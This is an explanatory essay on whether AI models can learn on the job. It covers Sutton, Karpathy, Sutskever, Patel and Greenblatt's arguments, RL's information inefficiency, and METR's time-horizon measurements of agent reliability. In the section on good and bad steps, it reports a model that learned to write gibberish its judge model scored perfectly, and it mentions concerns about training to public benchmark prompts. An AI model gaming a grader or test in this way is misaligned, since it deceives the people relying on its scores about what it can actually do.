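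Patel's biologist, whose laboratory prepared its slides in its own way, is a small example of a big world. The big world hypothesis gives a strong reason to think a worker must keep learning, but it doesn't establish that the learning has to happen in a model's weights. A note saying that this laboratory's stain makes certain dots look like macrophages also updates an approximation. Sutton's argument also requires that text can't carry enough of what experience teaches. Language models also no longer learn only from human writing, since RL gives them goals and scores their attempts, though in most cases only before release.

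When Patel put a version of Sutton's view to him in October, Karpathy questioned the comparison with animals. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in much that the animal never had to learn. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, and Karpathy saw pretraining on internet text as a crude but practical substitute. Patel replied that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge more than knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thought pretraining gave models both knowledge and general ways of solving problems, and that they might do better with less knowledge. He would have welcomed a single algorithm that learned everything from scratch, but wasn't sure one existed.

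Oak Lab's goal is a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which he helped develop. His claim goes beyond the 2024 experiments, which showed that the method preserves a network's ability to learn new tasks but didn't test whether the network remembers old ones. The method resets little-used units, which could erase skills that an agent needs only once a year.

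### What agents could retain by late 2026

By late 2026, commercial agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex had built-in routines for saving memories and skills, which are written procedures that an agent can reuse. The agents had some choice in what they saved, which could include a user's preferences, facts about a client, working code and records of earlier sessions. Doing a customer's work did not improve their weights, so anything they failed to write down was lost unless the developer happened to train a later model on something similar.

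In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues tested how much this kind of memory helps with AI research. Five agents worked through series of related half-hour tasks, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. In one condition, an agent kept its session and files from task to task, and in the other it started afresh each time.

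Memory helped all five agents find good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through a task, the agents scored an average of 24 points higher with memory than without it, on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the gap had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five still scored higher with memory. Much of the benefit may have come from a faster start. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier with memory. An agent scores zero until it submits something, so submitting a 70-point solution that much sooner would raise its average score over the half hour by about 21 points, which is almost exactly Kimi K3's total gain.

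Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes from related tasks, shuffled notes, or no notes. Relevant notes changed how the agents began and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result. An employer would still value the time saved, but an employee who learns a job usually does it better as well as faster, and the agents' work mostly didn't get better.

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, is closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In one sequence, an engineer's assistant lists the bug fixes that affect a chip, then tests them, applies them, gets the result through a security review and writes notices for customers. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise a failed submission once. It completed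 all five in 28 of the 120 sequences.

An agent could learn on the job and still fail an assignment, because passing required it to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items. A failure also ended the sequence. The exam didn't include agents whose memory was wiped before each sequence, a comparison its designers say is needed to measure what memory contributed. The software around a model made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments with one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 16.8% with another, OpenClaw. These programs manage what an agent remembers, among other things, so the result gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that users could get much more out of a model without changing its weights.

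The most encouraging result for that view comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had models play the same board game ten times. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice, and that they improved almost as much as people did. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. If these models ran with fixed weights, as commercial models normally do, they learned from what they kept in text, without the kind of new method that Sutton and Google were working on. But a board game has fixed rules, and players can see how they did. Patel's imaginary video editor would have six months to learn an audience's tastes, which change over time and which nobody can write down in full.

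## How much more experience models need than people

The models that improved over ten board games had first read far more text than any person could. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel put at nearly a million times as many. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, or 75,000 times as many. If models need that much more experience to learn anything, they may never learn jobs for which few examples exist, but the gap need not delay AGI much if companies can buy the extra experience.

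The ratio overstates the gap, because a leading model has learned far more law, medicine and foreign languages than any 18-year-old. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also noted that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas pretraining gives a model whatever text comes next.

Patel's examples of single skills are harder to dismiss. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years of moving around the world count as practice, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Models also learn slowly after pretraining. Patel wrote that teaching a model each new office skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in RL attempts each problem hundreds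 or thousands of times.

### Evolution, the senses and bigger models

One common reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for people. Patel answered that the human genome is far too small to store the weights of a leading model. The genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights take up terabytes. Another reply is that children also learn from what they see and hear, which might add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this and are no less intelligent.

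A third possibility is that models are just too small, since larger ones learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel put leading models at around 5 trillion weights. He tested this idea with the *Chinchilla* scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of weights *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data:

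loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors from limited model size and limited data. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the error from limited size is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the error from limited data. An infinitely large model would have no error from limited size, so it could reach the same loss with 1.82 times as much error from limited data. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

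Patel rounded this to ten. A factor of ten is much smaller than a gap of thousands or more, so he concluded that people must be on a different scaling curve. The calculation shows that size alone won't close the gap for models trained in the usual way, but not how hard it would be to find a better training method.

### Ilya Sutskever: two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case that this gap is fundamental. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that they did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. As an example, he described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

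Sutskever explained this by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. He suspected that companies also design RL training with public tests in mind, which raises scores without improving general ability.

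Sutskever accepted that evolution might explain some human learning. Children can learn to drive quickly partly because they already see so well, and he thought that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming. He argued that if people learn even these subjects quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning. He said he had opinions about what it was but couldn't discuss them, because AI companies no longer share such ideas freely.

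He therefore expected progress to depend more on research than on scale. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between late 2030 and 2045.

That range doesn't seem to be a revision, since Sutskever does not appear to have published an earlier one. In July 2023, he and Jan Leike wrote for OpenAI only that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. He had also said before that the field was returning to an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His forecast is for a different kind of system from what most people call AGI. He said that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and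 rely on continual learning. He hoped to build something more like a very bright 15-year-old who could go out and learn to be a doctor or a programmer.

The comparison of the two students is a good argument that high test scores can coexist with poor judgement, but it doesn't show how long improving that judgement will take. A 15-year range is also wide enough for people with short timelines to agree with him.

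### One score for a long attempt

The shortage of information in training is easiest to calculate for RL. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, and less if the result was predictable.

In a 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel compared a learner who is told the right answer with one who is told only whether its own answer was right. If the learner gives the right answer with probability *p*, being told the answer provides −log₂ *p* bits. A pass-or-fail score provides at most −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average. For a one-word answer, that works out as follows:

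| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The table quantifies Douglas's point that a model must sometimes succeed to learn from RL. It also shows why developers give a model harder problems as it improves.

Most attempts are also much longer than one word. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated how this affects the information per token. In pretraining, each new token can provide up to about 16 bits at first, but only around 3 once the model has learned to predict text fairly well. As a check, Ord divided the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training data, using rough public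 estimates for both, and also got about 3 bits per token.

Suppose a programming agent writes 20,000 tokens in each attempt at a problem and passes half the time. Each attempt provides one bit of information, while pretraining on 20,000 tokens would provide about 60,000 bits. If the agent passes only one attempt in a hundred, each attempt provides 0.08 bits, and pretraining provides roughly 740,000 times as much.

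Ord estimated that the reasoning models of the time gained less than one bit of information from RL per 10,000 tokens, and that agents working on the longest tasks in METR's tests gained less than one bit per million. The second estimate rests on a guess that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens per task. He concluded that RL could reduce the information a model gets per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and that the reduction would grow as developers trained agents on longer tasks.

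### Good steps and bad steps

The single score also applies to everything the model did. Suppose the agent deletes a file it needs, notices, restores it and then fixes the bug. It passes, so training makes all of those steps more likely, including deleting the file. Karpathy complained about this in his October 2025 interview, comparing RL to "sucking supervision through a straw". He said that a person who solved a problem would look back and work out which parts went well.

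RL still works because agents that delete files fail more often than agents that don't. Over enough attempts, the failures outweigh the lucky successes, and training makes deletion less likely. But this takes many attempts, each of which may involve hours of work.

Sutskever thought value functions would help. These estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well, as a chess player knows that losing a piece was bad without finishing the game. An agent that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could then learn immediately to avoid it. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had found such estimates difficult to train. Using another language model as a judge can also fail. Karpathy described a model that seemed to be solving every maths problem perfectly but had learned to write a kind of gibberish that its judge gave full marks. Sutskever also thought that a value function would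 only make RL faster, and that poor generalisation was the deeper problem.

### Few bits, well aimed

RL works surprisingly well for a method that seems to provide so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post on Beren Millidge's blog, points out that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates to its weights. Sometimes ten updates bring a clear improvement, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. Each update draws on many attempts, so counting updates understates how much experience RL uses, but the gains are still much larger than the number of bits would suggest.

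The post's explanation is that most of what a model learns from predicting the next token of a web page is irrelevant to a task such as fixing a bug, while a pass-or-fail score is entirely about whether the model fixed it. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, provides many more bits than RL does from the same text. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation should work far better than RL, but it works less well. The post calls its theory speculative, though the comparison with imitation is a strong reason not to treat Ord's ratio as a measure of how much useful learning a company gets for its money.

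Ord had anticipated part of this reply. He warned that his figures were upper limits on what a model could learn, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He expected RL to bring narrower progress. Pretraining on all of human writing had given models abilities that even their makers didn't know about, and he predicted fewer such surprises as companies relied more on RL. According to the post on Millidge's blog, too, RL mostly improves performance on the tasks it rewards, and only if the model can nearly do them already.

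This fits the example of the two students and supports Patel's view that companies have to train skills one at a time. But the gains may not have been as narrow as Ord expected. In a 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt said it was hard to name a kind of work at which models had not improved a lot since GPT-4, even when results are difficult to check. He gave essay writing as an example. This was his impression, and pretraining also improved over those years, so it doesn't show that RL caused the broader gains.

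Using OpenAI's results for its reasoning models, Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer took about 10,000 times as much RL. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL. Ord thought companies had managed such increases only because they started from almost nothing, and that further increases would soon become impractical.

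If Ord was right, progress from RL should have slowed within a year or two, which would be a reason for later timelines. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on RL scaling were thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling fast. Ord's extrapolation also holds the training method and the tasks constant, but companies were changing both. The models of early 2026 were good enough that Kokotajlo and Greenblatt moved their forecasts earlier, so any slowdown Ord's figures imply had not yet appeared in the results they watched.

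### More than three thousand lifetimes

In his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, Greenblatt compared people and models by computation instead of words. He put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and the largest training runs at nearly 10²⁷:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If a company found a method that learned as well as a person from the same experience, with no more computation, a single training run could cover more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt therefore thought such a model would be vastly superhuman almost at once.

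The lifetime estimate is equivalent to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 years, but nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Sutskever suggested that neurons might do more than researchers think. If they do a thousand times more than Greenblatt assumed, almost all of the surplus disappears. The figure for training runs is also uncertain, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 330 times the lifetime estimate.

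The calculation is better evidence for a sudden change than for an early one. It gives a reason to think that companies already have enough chips and wouldn't need years of construction once someone found the method, but it doesn't help predict when that will happen. The same ratio supports the argument that AGI is far off equally well, because models that had used thousands of lifetimes of computation still couldn't learn Patel's preferences as well as a new employee could.

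Progress at a fixed amount of computation suggests how quickly developers have been closing the gap. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime. He thought the same amount in 2026 could produce a model moderately better than GPT-4. That is a big improvement in six years, but GPT-4 was still far from able to learn a job.

### Training once and copying

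Companies can also accept that models learn slowly and pay for the extra practice. Suppose a person needs 200 hours to learn to reconcile a set of accounts, and a model needs 10,000 times as many. At $5 for each hour of simulated practice, training the model costs $10 million. If a million businesses use copies of the trained model, that comes to $10 per business. Paying a trainee $30 an hour for 200 hours costs $6,000.

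In Patel's biologist example, however, if the model needed as much practice to recognise macrophages on one laboratory's slides, that laboratory would have to pay the whole $10 million. Copying therefore spreads the cost of slow learning when many customers need the same skill, but does little for knowledge that only one employer needs.

By June 2026 Patel accepted much of this. He wrote that companies could be "ludicrously inefficient" in training their models and still make a lot of money, because they could spread the cost over billions of sessions. AI companies' growing revenue suggested to him that common tasks had enormous value. But he thought many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involved problems far from anything in the training data, and he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

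Patel and Greenblatt also disagreed about how much of the extra experience had to come from people. In their debate, Patel argued that models had become good at programming largely because experts had put their judgement into examples and RL environments. He cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds such environments. Greenblatt guessed that leading companies spent 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, and that cutting the supply of expert data to a quarter would make little difference. He thought RL environments had improved mainly because developers knew better what to build and used AI to build it.

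Patel replied that oil is about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He was right that an input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending. But if Greenblatt is right that models can now produce much of their own practice material, slow learning will keep getting less expensive even if models don't learn any faster.

### Better data or better learners

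Researchers usually measure progress in training by how much less computation a new method needs to reach a given score. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues have estimated that pretraining became about three times as efficient each year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms in general became about six times as efficient each year. If either rate continued, models would soon need thousands of times less computation to reach the same score. But in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that different assumptions could change some estimates of this kind by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may have come from better data.

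In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model designs. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using the latest of both reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or about 1.57 per year.

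These models were tiny, each trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, and some design improvements only matter at larger scales. Patel and Han also thought careful data selection might matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about the leading models. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion the previous August, though it reported signs that real algorithmic advances were starting to contribute more.

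Cleaner text can make a model cheaper to train without making it any better at learning from experience. Similarly, a student with a better textbook will pass the exam sooner but won't learn the next subject any faster without a good textbook for it. A threefold or sixfold annual gain in efficiency therefore doesn't measure how fast models are catching up with people as learners.

### Starting on something new

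In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel (2026) still named how quickly people master unfamiliar video games as one of the key differences between people and AI, but he gave no measurements. The newest models' results on Epoch AI's board-game test suggest that this difference has become much smaller in at least some games.

Those models learned the game quickly after very slow and expensive training, as Greenblatt had expected. In his debate with Patel, he suggested training models in a huge variety of RL environments where they must work out an unfamiliar situation, learn from feedback and cope with limited resources. A model trained this way could get better at learning. The company would pay for the inefficient training once, and every copy would then pick up new work quickly.

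Patel doubted this would carry over from tasks a computer can check to tasks like persuading a president or running Google. He said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought someone good at picking up new fields would do fairly well after some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are not very deep.

His own example was a large, unfamiliar codebase. He estimated that the leading models of mid-2026 could understand it after an hour about as well as a programmer who had worked on it for a few weeks, whereas Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet might have matched only a day's work. After that hour, the mid-2026 models' understanding levelled off, and they could not match someone who had spent two years on the code. Patel's imaginary video editor, with six months on the job, falls between the programmer with a few weeks'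 experience and the one with two years'.

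## How fast agents become reliable on long tasks

An agent that can understand a codebase in an hour may still ruin a week's work on it with one mistake it doesn't notice. Karpathy's march of nines makes progress on this sound slow, and the rapid doubling in the length of tasks agents can finish, which Greenblatt relied on, makes it sound very fast, but both descriptions can be accurate. How soon agents become reliable depends mostly on how long each doubling takes and whether the trend extends beyond tidy programming tasks.

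### Compounding error

Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent finishes the job correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 500 steps the chance falls to 0.7%. To finish a 500-step job correctly 90% of the time, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 4,700 steps.

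In real work, an agent can go back and fix its mistakes, so a single error need not ruin the job. If it fixes nine of every ten mistakes, its effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, the same as if it had made a tenth as many. It then finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time and the 500-step job 61% of the time.

Agents were getting better at abandoning actions that didn't work before 2025. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed attempts by two OpenAI models. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, while the newer o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 could do more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

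### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted to measure models as different as GPT-2 and o3 on a single scale. For their March 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

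METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed their work. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, it relied on researchers' estimates instead. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and software scored the results.

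An agent usually succeeds less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to this decline for each agent:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish faster than people when they succeed.

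The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Across the leading models of those six years, it doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, the 50% horizon would pass one month of work between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

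The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. On some of METR's own past programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. An hour on METR's scale can therefore mean only 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the project. This gap includes the advantage that Patel attributed to learning on the job, and a longer time horizon doesn't show that agents have closed it.

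### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He supposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success then decays like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This model compounds errors over minutes instead of steps, and it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

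The formula also gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. For a success rate *p*, it is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). Take an agent with a half-life of two hours:

- Its 80% horizon is 2 × 0.322 hours, or about 39 minutes.
- Its 99% horizon is 2 × 0.0145 hours, which is less than two minutes.

An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time is thus 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a minute or two. To complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time, it would need a half-life of 8 ÷ 0.0145, or about 552 hours. That is 276 times its present two hours, so the half-life would have to double about 8.1 times (log₂ 276).

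| Required success on an eight-hour task | Half-life needed | Doublings from two hours | Time at seven months per doubling | Time at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 2.0 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 80% | 25 hours | 3.6 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 90% | 53 hours | 4.7 | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 552 hours | 8.1 | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 99.9% | 5,542 hours | 11.4 | 6.7 years | 3.8 years |

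Each extra nine means failing a tenth as often, which requires a half-life about ten times as long, or roughly 3.3 doublings. Each nine therefore takes the same amount of time, consistent with Karpathy's account, even though the half-life is growing exponentially. At seven months per doubling, a nine takes about 23 months. That falls within the 20 to 30 months per nine implied by Karpathy's recollection of Tesla, though self-driving and programming have little in common that would explain the match. At four months per doubling, a nine takes just over a year.

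Someone who accepts both the march of nines and METR's trend can therefore expect very reliable agents in the late 2020s or well into the 2030s, depending on the doubling time and on how many nines the job needs.

### Where the constant rate breaks down

Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, a difference Ord thought was within the margin of error. The prediction was further off for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures copied from METR's report in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues also found a four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons across models, larger than the threefold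 gap Ord predicts. These results suggest that his formula overestimates agents' horizons at higher reliability.

If METR's curve is right instead, GPT-5's two horizons imply that each further nine of reliability takes a little over four doublings, still a constant number, but more than under the other formula. An agent with the same curve and a two-hour horizon would need about ten doublings to reach 99% on an eight-hour task. That would take 5.9 years at seven months per doubling, or 3.4 years at four months. Neither formula has much support at 99%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

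One reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always completes the same half of its tasks, an employer who can tell which half can use it straight away, whereas an agent that fails half of all attempts at random needs constant supervision.

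Ord later dropped the constant hazard rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on", so an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Zhao showed that time-horizon curves can't establish a declining rate either. If some tasks are harder than others, agents will fail the hard ones early on the curve, and the hazard rate will appear to fall even if it stays constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

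Repeating the same task gives better evidence. If each task had its own constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row would be exactly as hard as succeeding once at a similar task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary one. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4. Agents' results on a given task are therefore more consistent than Ord's 2025 model allows, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is similar at every length.

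Zhao also ran four experiments in which two openly available reasoning models carried out a series of simple steps that a computer could check one by one. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, the models made more mistakes even on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, and an employer can't work out an agent's reliability on a week-long project just by multiplying its success rates on the separate days.

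### Did agents save programmers time?

A time horizon measures what an agent can finish alone, but in 2025 most programmers worked alongside their tools. METR tested whether this made them faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature open-source projects for an average of five years and who supplied 246 real tasks from those projects. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude models.

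Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The trial was small, and its setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their code extremely well. METR's contractors had shown how much that knowledge helps. Beginners or people starting a new project might have gained from the same tools. But the trial showed that help from an unreliable agent can take more time than it saves, because someone has to check and repair what it produces. It also gave reason not to trust users' impressions, including the favourable ones that became common in 2026.

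In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools and more developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, and METR considered both results unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial missed the people and tasks with the most to gain.

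METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the newer tools probably sped developers up, and by more than the raw figures suggest. It also noted that developers had begun to run several agents at once on different tasks, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done. By early 2026 the previous year's slowdown no longer described current tools, even if nobody had a good measurement to replace it.

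METR later tried a design in which nobody had to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured outcome, and it compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

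### The trend by late 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, at 196.5 days, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the latter figure as about 129 days after a correction in March, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

The newest models soon reached the limit of what these tasks could measure. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how newer models overtook that forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks after the prediction, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12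 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few tasks difficult enough to show where the model would start to fail. In May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Even so, the acceleration is hard to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, at just over three months each. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, each doubling still took less than five months. If horizons doubled every 129 days, a 12-hour horizon would grow to a month of work by about the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues gave.

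Critics have found more fault with METR's time horizons themselves than with their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The post *How to game the METR plot* argued that just 14 prompts had "ruled AI discourse in 2025", and that companies could train for them, perhaps unintentionally, because their topics were public.

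Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Tasks that take people 30 minutes turned out to be barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason not to read too much into progress below 30 minutes. But it can't explain how fast horizons grew in 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by the start of that year.

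On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress was uneven, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

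### Success rates on real work

Every task in METR's original suite had clear instructions and could be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Agents were improving about as fast on the messy tasks as on the tidy ones, so messiness seemed more likely to delay reliable agents than to prevent them. But even METR's messiest tasks were less messy than most jobs.

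Much better evidence on this came from AI companies in November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents performed on the company's internal work. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

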